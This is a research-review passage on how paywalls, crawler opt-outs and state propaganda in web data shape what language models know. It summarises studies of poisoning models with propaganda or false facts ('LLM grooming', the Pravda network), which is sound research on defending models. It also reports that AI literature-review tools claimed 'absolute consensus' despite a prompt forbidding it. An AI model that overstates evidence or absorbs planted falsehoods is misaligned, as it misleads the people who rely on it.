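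The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on 40 billion words that excluded the copyrighted books and newspapers, and another on 82 billion words that included them. Both trained for the same number of steps. The second model scored 6.73% higher on average across 28 Norwegian tasks. The researchers also continued training the first model on selected material.

| Copyrighted material | Average gain over the first model |
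| --- | --- |
| Everything, from the start of training | 6.73% |
| Non-fiction books and newspapers | 6.52% |
| Newspapers | 6.37% |
| Non-fiction books | 3.22% |
| Fiction | −1.40% |

Newspapers alone produced nearly the whole gain, with only about half as many words as the books. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the newspaper model was trained for 10,000 steps beyond the baseline's 64,000. But the extra training can't fully explain the gain, since the fiction model also had 10,000 more steps and got worse.

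The benefit nearly disappeared when the researchers started with Mistral 7B, an existing model trained mostly on English, instead of training from scratch. Mistral without added copyrighted material ranked first of the four main models on world knowledge, and Mistral with it ranked second. De la Rosa and colleagues suggest that either Mistral had already been trained on so much text that more made little difference, or its training data already included similar copyrighted material. Its developer hasn't disclosed that data, so the experiment can't show which explanation is correct. If the second is correct, the result isn't evidence that a model can do without newspapers.

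After seeing the project's results, some rights-holders objected to the release of models trained on their newspapers, which the first dataset had included under an earlier agreement. The researchers removed about a billion words and trained replacement models, which performed about as well. Apparently, removing some newspapers does not measurably harm a Norwegian model, but removing most of them does some harm.

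These gains are averages over translation, summarisation, grammar and other skills, so they don't measure how many news facts a model knows. Newspapers may have helped mainly by providing good Norwegian prose, which is scarcer than good English prose. Norwegian reports are also probably republished less often in their own language than English ones, so copies would make up for less of the missing journalism.

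*Reading the News*, a Swedish study, separates knowledge from general ability more clearly. Borggren, Kunz and Kuhlmann (2026) continued training an 8-billion-parameter model on 14.6 million articles from the archives of Bonnier News, a large Swedish publisher. Their scale sets guessing at 0 and a perfect score at 100. The better of two training methods raised the model's score for facts about Sweden from 20.6 to 42.2 and its score on general-knowledge quizzes from 60.1 to 71.4. Its score on a translated version of MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, fell from 58.1 to 53.3.

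Adding news text doubled the model's score on national facts but lowered its score on a standard knowledge test. General tests may therefore also miss what a model loses when journalism is absent. This is a serious weakness in the ten tests behind Fan and colleagues' main result.

However, news accounted for only part of the Swedish improvement. About 30% of the training mixture was computer code, English text and non-news Swedish text. In earlier trials with a 3-billion-parameter model, adding the non-news Swedish text consistently raised quiz scores, probably because it included Wikipedia. Training on news alone lowered that smaller model's average across the researchers' six editorial tasks from 39.7 to 37.0. Borggren and colleagues could not check how many of the articles were already in the original model's training data.

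### Obscure and local facts

Tests of obscure facts ought to be better at detecting missing journalism, but one of them became less suitable when it was revised to respect publishers' wishes. *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revision of a well-known set of short factual questions, removed 809 of 2,664 questions (30.4%) because their reference pages were on sites that restrict AI use, and the answers to some niche questions might exist on very few websites. Opted-out sites supplied only 8% of the tokens in Fan and colleagues' dataset. The two figures use different lists of crawlers, and a question's reference page need not be the only page with the answer. Even so, they suggest that these sites matter more for obscure facts than their share of tokens implies.

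Developers have already applied the same kind of opt-out to models meant for public use. For the open multilingual models in *Apertus* (2025), developers checked robots.txt files in January 2025 and removed blocked sites from crawls going back to 2013. They estimate that this removed about 8% of English tokens and 4% of tokens in other languages. Measuring how much knowledge the models lost as a result would require training a second model of the same size with the blocked pages included.

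Fan and colleagues used robots.txt files from January 2025, so the gap they measured doesn't reflect sites that opted out later. They tried to anticipate further opt-outs by removing 1,158 publishers, but there are far more news sites than that. Lazzaroni and colleagues found articles from about 103,000 domains, two thirds of them too little visited to be among the world's million most popular. The dataset would therefore still have contained news from many small outlets.

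A model trained on local journalism won't necessarily use it. *MAPLE* introduced 18,700 test items from English-language news, which ask the same question about two places with different correct answers. Models can memorise both answers and still give the more globally prominent one, whichever place the question is about. In experiments with 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter models, source and location labels in the training text made the models better at changing their answer to suit the place. So a model may get a question about a small country wrong because it hasn't connected a fact with the place, and adding more articles without such labels might not fix that.

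A reader in a small country can't assume that web search will make up for local reporting missing from a model's training data. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) compared language models that search the web with ordinary search engines in nine countries. For local users, every language model returned a smaller share of domestic news than the average search engine did. Some individual countries were exceptions. For example, GPT-4o returned more domestic news than Google in Peru and El Salvador.

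### What a teaser keeps

The teaser of a paywalled news report may be more useful than its length suggests. News writers traditionally put the main facts first and the details in descending order of importance, so that an editor can cut from the end. The 80-word bridge teaser covers the vote, the location, the cost, the timetable and the diversion for drivers, so 8% of the report could answer most of a casual reader's questions.

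Besides the engineers' objections, the missing 920 words probably include which commissioner voted against the bridge and why, the history of the cost estimate, and any correction at the foot of the page. A teaser can also mislead without containing an error. If an article reports an accusation in its first paragraph and the reply in its tenth, a model trained on the teaser gets only the accusation.

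The opening facts are also the ones other outlets are most likely to repeat. A model that never sees the teaser may still learn the bridge's cost from a radio station's website or the county's own announcement. The objections are less likely to appear elsewhere, and the teaser doesn't include them. For widely covered events, a teaser therefore probably adds little to what a model would learn anyway. It adds more when no one else reported the event, though a model may not store a fact that appears only once.

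Some journalism doesn't put its main facts first. A long investigation may open with a scene, such as a driver waiting at a closed bridge, and reach its findings several paragraphs later. Its teaser could contain 80 words of description and no findings. When the server cuts articles off, the most expensive reporting may therefore lose the most information.

Fan and colleagues removed whole websites, so their experiment doesn't test any of this. A better test would train three matched models, one on full articles, one on only their first 80 words and one on neither, then ask them separate questions about the opening and the rest. If republication works as Fan and colleagues suppose, all three models should do about equally well on the openings of widely covered stories. The model trained on full articles should have its largest advantage on details from further down, especially in stories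 that only one outlet reported.

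## Scholarship behind paywalls: what models recall and what research agents find

A paywalled academic paper usually has a free abstract, which, unlike a newspaper's teaser, summarises the whole piece, including its conclusion. A model that reads only the abstract still gets the main finding, but it may miss the evidence for that finding and the reasons to doubt it.

### What is free and what is not

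Publishers of subscription journals generally let anyone see a paper's title, authors, date and abstract, and often its references. Only subscribers get the methods, tables and discussion of limitations. Sometimes the authors have posted a free version online, called a preprint, usually before other researchers have reviewed it. Some publishers also sell the full text of their papers to AI companies.

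Free copies are missing for a large share of the literature. *Affinage* (Di Bernardo and Cheeseman, 2026) used language models to describe what nearly every human protein-coding gene does. For a test set of 100 genes, three services that provide free copies supplied the full text of only about 46% of the cited papers.

Even an accurate abstract leaves out a lot. *How (Not) To Write a Software Engineering Abstract* (2025) estimates that 55% of abstracts in that field omit information the reader needs, usually a number, that could have been added in a few words. In one paper, the abstract reads "random sampling is rare", while a table gives the figure as 8% of cases. A model that has only the abstract can't learn that figure.

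### One drug trial, two abstracts

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look better than the evidence supports. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints an example from a trial with 400 patients whose advanced breast cancer had worsened despite earlier hormone treatment. Boutron's team had already replaced the drugs' names with "treatment A" and "comparator B" and written a second version of the abstract without the spin.

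The trial's main outcome was the time until the cancer got worse. The hazard ratio was 0.92, meaning that at any given moment the cancer was progressing at an estimated 8% lower rate in patients on treatment A than in those on treatment B. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.74 to 1.14, so the data were compatible with anything from a 26% lower rate to a 14% higher one. The trial had not shown that A was better than B, or even that it was at least as good.

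| | Published abstract | Version without spin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main outcome | A "was as effective as" B | A "was not more effective than" B |
| Time until treatment failed | Not mentioned | 4.6 months with A and 3.3 with B, not a significant difference |
| Deaths | Not mentioned | 35.4% with A and 33.5% with B |
| Conclusion | A was "at least as effective", with results "slightly favoring" it | A "was not more effective" |

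Boutron's team presumably took the two missing results from the full article. Someone who read only the published abstract would not learn that the trial had measured the time until treatment failed, because the abstract also omits it from the list of outcomes. But the abstract does include the confidence interval, so a careful reader could have caught the overstated conclusion without paying for the article.

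Estimates of how often this happens depend on the field and on what counts as an overstatement. Boutron's group found spin in about 60% of abstracts from trials with no significant result on the main outcome. *Overstatements in abstract conclusions claiming effectiveness of interventions in psychiatry* compared 60 abstracts with their full papers. It found that 44 abstracts claimed the treatment was superior, but only 30 papers reported a significant difference on every main outcome, and 20 of the 60 abstracts overstated the results. *A scoping review of comparisons between abstracts and full reports* cites a study of psychology journals that found a lower rate, with 13% of abstracts making a claim that was inconsistent with the article or absent from it.

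Developers also use abstracts to teach models how to summarise. *Less is More* (2026) notes that datasets for scientific summarisation commonly treat a paper's abstract as its ideal summary. A model trained on exaggerated abstracts may learn to exaggerate even when given the full text.

### How models read abstracts

Yun and colleagues gave 22 models 30 cancer abstracts, each with and without spin, and asked how likely the treatment was to benefit patients, on a scale from 0 to 10. Spin raised every model's rating by more than the 0.71 points it had added in the earlier study with human experts. When the models rewrote the abstracts in plain language, the spin carried over.

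When asked directly, the models correctly identified whether an abstract contained spin 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 97% of the time. Even models that were good at this rated the spun versions higher. All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may be less easily swayed.

A model that sees only part of an abstract can be misled even when the text contains no spin. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, asked three OpenAI models whether each of 250 cancer trials had met its main goal. The best of them, o1, was right 97% of the time with the title and full abstract and 92% of the time with only the abstract's conclusions. It wrongly judged ten trials successful when given only the conclusions, but not when given the full abstract. Six of those conclusions did not mention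 the main outcome. Another of the ten trials compared ibandronic acid with zoledronic acid, and its conclusions correctly reported that zoledronic acid was superior. The model probably treated zoledronic acid as the drug under test, when it was the established drug used for comparison.

Neither experiment compared abstracts with full papers, but *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) came closer. Thelwall gave complete articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, and asked it to rate from 1 to 10 how strongly the authors stated their main result in the abstract, the discussion and the conclusions. In six journals, covering subjects such as healthcare, chemistry and electronics, the discussion got the lowest average rating. In the humanities and social science journals, the three sections scored about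 the same.

This supports the worry that a model with only abstracts will sound too certain, but doesn't test it directly, because the model had the whole article each time. Thelwall used one model and articles from one publisher, and the prompt always asked about the three sections in the same order, which could have affected the ratings.

There is also evidence that abstracts are enough for some purposes. Di Bernardo and Cheeseman repeated their work on the 100 test genes, using full papers where they could get them. For the 76 genes that both versions covered properly, the number of findings rose from 925 to 1,075, or 16.2%. But another model that compared the final descriptions rated the full-text version better 20 times, the abstract-only version better 24 times, and the two as tied 33 times. More than half of the papers were still available only as abstracts, so complete access would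 probably add more than this experiment showed.

*Abstracts or full text?* (2026) found that models wrote better summaries for the general public from biomedical abstracts than from full articles. An abstract puts the main points first, and a short summary needs little detail about the methods. The rest of the article matters more when someone asks how large an effect was, whom the researchers studied or what might have gone wrong. A test that rewards clear and relevant summaries may not penalise one that repeats an overstated conclusion.

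### What models recall without searching

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested which papers models remember by asking ten commercial models, without web search, for references on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate and environmental science, biomedicine and AI. Naser's software compared the resulting 69,557 citations with three scholarly databases by title, authors and year, and confirmed 40,529 of them. Many of the others were distorted versions of real papers.

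The share of confirmed citations that pointed to open-access papers, which anyone can read for free, ranged from 77.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 91.8% for GPT-5 mini. As a baseline, Naser says 50% to 55% of all published papers are open access, but he gives no source for this figure.

The obvious explanation is that the models were trained mainly on free papers and therefore recall them better. Consistent with this, the models with the highest open-access shares also tended to have the fewest unconfirmed citations. The share of unconfirmed citations was highest in structural engineering (50.1%), where most journals charge for access, and lowest in AI (26.6%), where researchers post much of their work as preprints. Naser acknowledges that the pattern doesn't establish a cause.

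Popularity could produce the same pattern. The median confirmed citation was to a paper with 359 to 1,133 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. Open-access papers also tend to attract more citations. Suppose half of a field's papers are open access, but 85% of its most famous ones are. A model that remembers only famous papers would then give 85% open-access citations, even if access had no direct effect on what it learned.

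Naser's own table is consistent with this. Across the ten models, the correlation between the open-access share and the median citation count is about 0.8, so models that cite a larger share of open-access papers also tend to cite better-known ones. *Citing Less Critically* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found the same bias towards highly cited papers in a field where access varies little. The study removed citations from 1,746 papers on language processing and had six models fill the gaps. The papers the models chose were 1.3 to 4.5 times as highly cited as the originals.

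A model also needs only a paper's title, authors, journal and year to cite it. These details are free to read even when the paper is paywalled, and they appear in the reference list of every paper that cites it. A famous subscription paper may therefore be cited thousands of times in a training dataset that contains none of its text. Naser's test measures whether a model has learned that a paper exists, so a model could pass without knowing what the paper found.

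The comparison with 50% to 55% also has problems. It applies one baseline to four fields with very different publishing habits, and Naser doesn't report open-access shares by field. One of the three databases, OpenAlex, covers free papers and preprints especially well, so his software may have been more likely to confirm a citation if the paper was free.

Models appear to cite free papers more often than those papers' share of the literature would predict, but the audit can't show how much of the difference comes from missing full text. A better test would match free and paywalled papers by field, year and number of citations, then compare how often models recall each kind. Matching by citations could still hide part of the effect, because a paper may have gained some of its citations by being free.

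The results also provide little evidence about the strongest systems, because Naser left out the largest models and any product that searches for sources. The librarian Tay, in *What Academic "Deep Research" Is Really For*, considers invented references a largely solved problem for academic tools that do search, but keeping a report faithful to its sources is still hard.

### What research agents can reach

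In *Deep research and open access*, Wheeler (2025) sorted the 77 sources in a report by Google's Gemini on officers' mental health. Half were peer-reviewed papers with free full text. For another ten papers, he judged that Gemini had only the abstract. He examined only this one report, and nobody knew which papers Gemini should have found.

In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) asked AI tools to find every article containing the phrase "Spanish plume", the term for a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. They had a complete list to compare the results with, because Schultz had previously published a review of the 102 peer-reviewed articles he and others had found that used the term. They gave every tool the same prompt and withheld the review.

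Five tools together found 57 of the 102 articles. OpenAI's Codex had the best single result, with 42. Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code are coding agents that run on a user's computer and can use the user's browser, so the researchers could rerun each after logging in to the University of Manchester's library.

| Articles found | Codex, no login | Codex, with login | Claude Code, no login | Claude Code, with login |
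| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 102 articles | 42 | 82 | 15 | 79 |
| The 62 on Wiley's platform | 21 | 53 | 12 | 53 |
| Published before 2000 | 28% | 72% | 6% | 39% |
| Published in 2020 or later | 59% | 74% | 33% | 93% |

Claude Code found more than five times as many articles with the login as without it, and Codex found nearly twice as many. This is strong evidence that lack of access limited the agents more than any inability to search. But the login also got them past some websites that had been blocking them, so the increase doesn't isolate the effect of paywalls. The researchers identified several barriers, and a subscription removes only some of them.

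| Barrier | What happened | Would paying for access help? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subscription | Neither agent could use the Web of Science database without the university's subscription | Yes |
| Refusal of bots | The American Meteorological Society's site blocked Claude Code, which found none of its 11 articles; it admitted Codex, which found 8 | Not in itself, since these articles are free a year after publication |
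| Scanned pages | Wiley provides the text of articles in the journal *Weather* from before about 2005 only as images, so a search can't match the phrase | No |
| Indexes without full text | Web of Science searches titles, abstracts and keywords and returned 11 results; Google Scholar searches full text and returned 183 | No |

The society's site blocking bots can explain at most 11 of the 64 articles that Claude Code gained. Forty-one of the 64 were Wiley articles, but the study doesn't show how many of those were paywalled and how many were on pages that had blocked the agent.

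Searching for an exact phrase also depends unusually heavily on full text. Of the 102 articles, 84 mention the Spanish plume only in passing, often far from the abstract. A search for papers about a subject should depend less on the body text, but the tools did poorly at finding those papers too. Before the login test, each of the five tools found 4 to 12 of the 18 articles that discuss the plume at length.

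The abstract also isn't always enough to recognise a relevant paper. *ScholarCatalyst* (2026), which tests whether agents can find papers that inspire new research, points out that a useful paper may look unrelated to a question if the abstract omits the relevant detail. Indexing the full text doesn't easily solve this, because software that searches by meaning handles long documents poorly.

Access to the full text did not guarantee accurate reading, either. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM the PDFs of all 102 articles. All three tools recognised the 18 substantial ones, but they also classified between 40% and 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. When the tools wrote literature reviews, experts who scored them found that all three overstated how much researchers agree. One review described "absolute consensus", although the prompt prohibited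 claiming consensus without evidence. The tools had the full text, so missing pages can't have caused this overconfidence.

The researchers ran each search once, on one topic, using entry-level subscriptions to the AI products. Another run might produce different totals, though chance alone is unlikely to explain a rise from 15 articles to 79.

### The "missing middle"

In their August 2026 Chronicle of Higher Education essay, *AI Is Ruining Scholarship*, Mya Poe and Dylan Dryer argued that AI-written literature reviews cite a few classics from the 1980s and early 1990s and a cluster of papers from 2023 onward, but little from the decades between. They blamed publishers' paywalls for this gap.

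The Spanish-plume test supports part of this. Without controlled access, the five tools together found 21 of the 27 articles from 2020 onward (78%) but only 34 of the 71 from 1995 to 2019 (48%). Only four of the 102 articles are from before 1995, too few to tell whether old classics do better than articles from the middle period.

Paywalls explain Codex's results well, since after the login it found about the same share of articles from before 2000 as from 2020 onward. But Claude Code still found only 39% of the older articles and 93% of the newer ones. Scanned pages may account for some of that difference. Before the login test, the five tools had found 2 of the 11 articles in *Weather* from before 2005, but 7 of the 11 from the same period in other journals. A researcher with every subscription may therefore still need to search for older work separately. The gaps are easier to find if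 the agent reports where it was blocked.

### Do researchers who use AI cite a narrower range of work?

*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers who use models turn to lesser-known papers, even if the models themselves favour famous, free ones. The study first examined 246 million visits to papers on arXiv, a free preprint site. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, visitors from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, relative to visitors from Google. They also opened slightly newer papers and ones with fewer citations.

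The researchers then examined 101.6 million citations in preprints from three sites and used software to detect which authors had begun writing with AI. Compared with similar authors who had not begun using AI, these authors became 11.9% more likely to cite books. The works they cited were on average about four and a half months newer and had 2.3% less citation impact.

These changes are small, and Kusumegi and colleagues do not claim that AI caused them. Their software looked for signs of AI writing in abstracts, which don't show whether an author used AI to find sources. The data end in June 2024, before the research agents in the Spanish-plume test existed.

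The study conflicts less with Naser's and Liu's results than it first appears to, because their models had to name papers from memory, which favours papers that appear often in training data. A search engine can return a paper that hardly anyone has cited, and a researcher then decides whether to use it. A model's tendency to name famous papers therefore may not carry over directly to what people cite.

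This is weaker evidence about paywalls. Every paper on arXiv is free, so visitors can move from famous papers to obscure ones without hitting a paywall. In the citation data, Kusumegi and colleagues measured the age and popularity of cited works and whether they were books, but not whether they were free to read. Researchers who use AI could be citing a wider range of work but a smaller share of paywalled work.

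## Whether free falsehood outweighs paywalled truth

In Current Affairs' *The Truth Is Paywalled But The Lies Are Free* (2020), the magazine's editor, Nathan J. Robinson, complained that readers have to pay for The New York Times, The New Yorker and the Financial Times, while Breitbart and InfoWars are free. He gave the example of an article by the law professor Richard Epstein that played down the coronavirus. The Hoover Institution, a think tank, let anyone read it, but the New Yorker interview that refuted it was only for subscribers.

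Robinson was writing about human readers. To conclude that language models will drift towards unreliable sources, one needs five premises:

1. Reliable outlets close their text to crawlers.
2. Unreliable outlets leave theirs open.
3. Crawlers respect the difference, so unreliable text makes up a growing share of what they collect.
4. Developers' filters don't correct the balance.
5. Models believe what they read most often.

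Researchers have tested parts of this chain, but no one appears to have tested all of it. That would mean training one model on the web as it was before publishers began blocking crawlers and another on what is left, then comparing how often each repeats falsehoods. In the nearest attempt, Fan and colleagues removed opted-out sites from the training data, which barely changed scores on general tests.

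### Which sites turn crawlers away

Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025), in *Is Misinformation More Open?*, compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites. They classified the sites using Media Bias/Fact Check, whose reviewers judge the political leaning and accuracy of news outlets. A site counted as misinformation if the reviewers had rated it low for both factual reporting and credibility and had labelled it either a questionable source or a purveyor of conspiracies and pseudoscience. A reputable site needed high ratings for both, and a label that was either "pro-science" or no further from the political centre than "left-center" or "right-center".

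The researchers downloaded each site's robots.txt file and looked for rules against 63 AI crawlers, including Common Crawl's CCBot. They used copies saved by the Internet Archive to see how the rules had changed. The percentages for these rules cover only sites that had a robots.txt file.

| | Reputable news | Misinformation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Working sites | 3,299 | 672 |
| Working sites with a robots.txt file | 3,179 | 493 |
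| Shut out at least one AI crawler, September 2023 | 23% | 4.6% |
| Shut out at least one AI crawler, 2025 | 60.0% | 9.1% |
| Shut out CCBot, September 2023 | 4.8% | 1.0% |
| Shut out CCBot, May 2025 | 48.2% | 3.1% |
| Average number of AI crawlers named, 2025 | 15.5 | 0.77 |

Most of the increase in blocking among reputable sites came early. By January 2024, five months after OpenAI announced its crawler, GPTBot, 50% of these sites blocked at least one AI crawler. The share blocking GPTBot itself was 52.7% in May 2024 and 52.5% a year later, so extrapolating the early trend would be a mistake. The three strictest sites, which each blocked 54 crawlers, belong to regional newspapers in Arkansas and Tennessee.

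A site without a robots.txt file places no such limit on crawlers. If those sites are included, about 58% of reputable sites and 7% of misinformation sites shut out at least one crawler, leaving 1,391 reputable sites and 627 misinformation sites that shut out none. Blocking therefore reduced the reputable sites' lead in this sample from about five to one to just over two to one. We can't extend these ratios to the web as a whole, because the sample depends on which outlets the reviewers chose to rate, and one site may publish a thousand times as much as another.

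The ratings are also limited because they rest on human judgement and mainly cover English-language outlets. The study leaves out strongly partisan outlets and those with mixed records on accuracy, so it compares only the two ends of a scale.

Popularity explains some of the gap. The researchers could reach 14 misinformation sites among the world's 10,000 most visited, and four of them (29%) blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 7% of misinformation sites in general. But reputable and misinformation sites still behaved differently among less popular sites, so the researchers concluded that popularity alone could not account for the gap.

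The gap is also much smaller for active blocking, in which a server refuses to send the page. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested each site's homepage under a neutral name and then under the names of two Anthropic crawlers, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI. Among sites that sent the page under the neutral name, 24.8% of the reputable ones and 25.6% of the misinformation ones refused ClaudeBot, while 16.9% and 9.8% refused both crawlers. Only one of the 56 misinformation sites that refused both had a matching rule in robots.txt, so some refusals may come from a hosting company's security settings rather than a decision about AI. Either way, the crawler doesn't get the page, so unreliable sites are less open than their robots.txt files suggest.

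None of these figures measures paywalls. Charging readers and blocking crawlers are separate decisions, as client-side paywalls and free sites with robots.txt rules showed. Robinson himself named The Guardian and The Intercept as valuable sources without paywalls. Wikipedia, official statistics, public broadcasters and many news agency reports are also free. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) searched the FineWeb dataset for pages from state and public media. It found 6.7 million English-language pages from Australia, 6.4 million from Britain and 5.0 million from Canada, all from outlets that a media-monitoring project rates as editorially independent.

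Paying doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Robinson recalls that a journal article he could not find for less than $39.95 turned out to be "garbage rather than gold". He also accuses The New York Times of arranging accurate facts so that they mislead. The evidence supports a weaker version of the first two premises. Reputable news sites ask AI crawlers to stay away far more often than misinformation sites do, but plenty of reliable text remains open.

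### What reaches the archive

Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues did not check whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt rules. They cite one team that found the major AI crawlers generally do, and another that found moderate compliance. Some of the violations the second team found came from bots that used another crawler's name. Publishers react when they learn of a violation. In July 2024, a month after news reports that Perplexity's crawler was ignoring robots.txt, 26 of the reputable sites changed their rules from partial access to none.

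Whether crawlers obey robots.txt matters less than when sites block them, because a new block doesn't remove pages from earlier crawls. In September 2023 fewer than 5% of reputable sites blocked CCBot, so until then robots.txt had kept little good journalism out of Common Crawl's archive. Events after 2023 can appear only in later crawls, which newer blocks can affect. Developers who apply current opt-outs to old crawls, as the makers of Apertus did, lose the older journalism as well.

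Li and colleagues provide rare evidence that the balance of sources in a real training dataset has shifted. They divided state media into outlets that a government controls and outlets with editorial independence, then tracked both through the English part of FineWeb. Controlled outlets supplied 39% of state media pages in 2013, about 60% from late 2016 to mid-2024, and 93% by mid-2025. Li and colleagues attribute the first jump to pages from controlled outlets more than doubling in 2016, and the second to a several-fold fall in pages from independent outlets in 2024, which they think happened because publishers opted out of crawling.

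But state media made up only 0.36% of all the dataset's pages in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. Multiplying these by the percentages above gives each group's share of the whole dataset:

| | 2013 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Government-controlled outlets | 0.14% | 0.18% |
| Editorially independent outlets | 0.22% | 0.01% |

Government-controlled news is hardly more common in the newest crawl than it was in 2013, but independent public media has nearly disappeared from the newest crawl. The outlets affected include some of the free broadcasters that look like the best counterexample to Robinson's argument. Their older pages are still in earlier crawls.

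Government control is a poor measure of unreliability, since the controlled group includes Al Jazeera and Voice of America as well as Russia's RT. Li and colleagues also applied 2025 ratings to every year, although Voice of America's parent agency had only just moved into the controlled group. The trend doesn't depend on that change, because the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82% with the 2022 ratings.

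### What filters miss

Even after filtering and deduplication, FineWeb contained 8.3 million English pages from Russian state outlets, more than from Britain's public media. This is unsurprising because common quality filters select pages based on how they are written, so a fluent news report can pass whether or not it is true.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, looked for Chinese government messages in CulturaX, another cleaned dataset made from Common Crawl. They searched 189 million Chinese-language web documents for long runs of words shared with either of two sources: 530,694 newspaper articles that followed central government scripts, and 198,872 articles from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents (1.64%) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular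 political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The rest were on other sites, where the scripted wording had spread through copying and quotation. A developer who removed every official Chinese outlet from the dataset would still miss most of the matching documents.

Some publishers appear to have built websites to influence chatbots. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), the Pravda network consists of 150 sites that only republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed aimed at chatbots more than at people. Researchers now call this tactic "LLM grooming". DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding the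 network's text in Common Crawl, along with text from RT and from Glassbridge, an operation close to the Chinese government. A major open model sometimes reproduced such text almost word for word, which is good evidence that it had trained on copies from somewhere, but not that it treats the text as true.

Developers can filter propaganda out of training data. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers took steps against Russian state propaganda in the training data because the state spreads it across the web in dozens of languages. They filtered Russian-language pages on certain topics, such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights, because Russian law punishes people who contradict the official position. They reasoned that the imbalance in these pages comes from censorship and doesn't reflect what Russian speakers think. This kind of filtering requires political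 judgements that many developers may prefer to avoid.

Deduplication should help against a network that republishes the same articles, but it often covers only one crawl at a time. FineWeb, for example, excludes copies within each crawl but not between crawls. Removing copies across the whole collection would shrink Li and colleagues' 118 million state media articles, which include those in other languages, to 58 million. Translations would remain because they share almost no wording with the original.

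Ordinary filtering therefore doesn't restore the balance between reliable and unreliable sources. For settled facts, the balance may need little correction, since Mohri and colleagues found that correct pages outnumber false ones by more than ten to one. The premise that free falsehood outweighs paywalled truth matters most for disputed politics and recent news.

### Do models believe what they read most?

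Repetition helps a model learn a statement. It is less clear whether the more common of two conflicting statements prevails, and several experiments suggest that factors besides frequency matter.

Waight and colleagues continued training Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion parameters and little Chinese in its original training data. They trained one version on scripted news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled outlets on the same topics and dates, and a third on a random selection of other Chinese web pages. They then asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted articles gave an answer more favourable to the government than the original model did. All three kinds of text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the largest effect.

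The model trained on 64,000 scripted news documents answered the question "Is China an autocracy?" by calling China a democratic country. The model trained on the same number of ordinary Chinese web pages called it an autocratic state, so quantity alone can't explain the difference. Waight and colleagues suggest that models pick up a message more easily when its phrasing is consistent.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested consistency more directly with small models trained from scratch on mathematics. Every problem appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition the errors were random, and in another they all followed the same false rule. Krestnikov measured how much probability a model gave the correct solution, compared with every wrong solution that the error-making software could have produced:

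share = P(correct) ÷ (P(correct) + sum of P(each possible wrong solution))

A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. The model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0% against random errors but 48.8% against the false rule. Smaller models showed no preference for the truth in either case. A model may therefore discount scattered mistakes that disagree with one another, but not a coordinated falsehood. However, a false rule that changed only the first step of each calculation lost slightly to the truth, even though it was consistent. These results come from a tiny model doing arithmetic and may not hold for a large one reading news, but they are a reason for concern because propaganda is consistent by design.

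A model might protect itself by learning which sources to trust. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested this in two stages:

1. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on questions and answers about them. The training text also included statements about who each alias stood for. Statements that began with one random tag always agreed with the answers, and statements that began with another never did.
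2. They trained the model on statements about new aliases, using the same two tags but no questions or answers. They then asked it about these people.

The model answered more questions correctly about people whose aliases came with the reliable tag. Nothing in the second stage rewarded it for treating the tags differently, so it must have carried the distinction over from the first. The effect was small, but it held up over 20 repetitions, became noticeable at about 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. However, when the researchers tested the model more directly by asking for the name behind an alias, they found that it had learned more from statements with a brand-new tag than from those with the reliable one, and they could not explain why.

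If models do something similar with the web, a false story on a site with a bad record should count for less than the same story on a good one. That would weaken the last premise considerably. But the model has to recognise the source, which training text usually leaves out, and it needs other text that shows the unreliable source is wrong. If reliable outlets disappear from the training data, the model loses that evidence, so it could get worse at discounting false stories as they make up more of the data.

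A model can also "believe" a falsehood in the sense of repeating it when asked, yet rarely act on it. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin." Asked directly, the models preferred the false capital at least 95.8% of the time. Tian and Rizoiu then used the models' answers in a game in which a fixed rule picks the capital from eight cities after seven yes-or-no questions. The false capital won only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Conversely, some models that preferred the correct capital when asked directly still gave answers that led the rule to the false one.

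Tian and Rizoiu repeated the exercise with a real rumour. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for various fire-related offences and charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires. The researchers trained a model on text that included 100 passages from the posts, less than 2% of the total, and then asked it 12 general questions about the fires. They did this three times, and the models asserted arson arrests in 15 of the 36 answers, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text.
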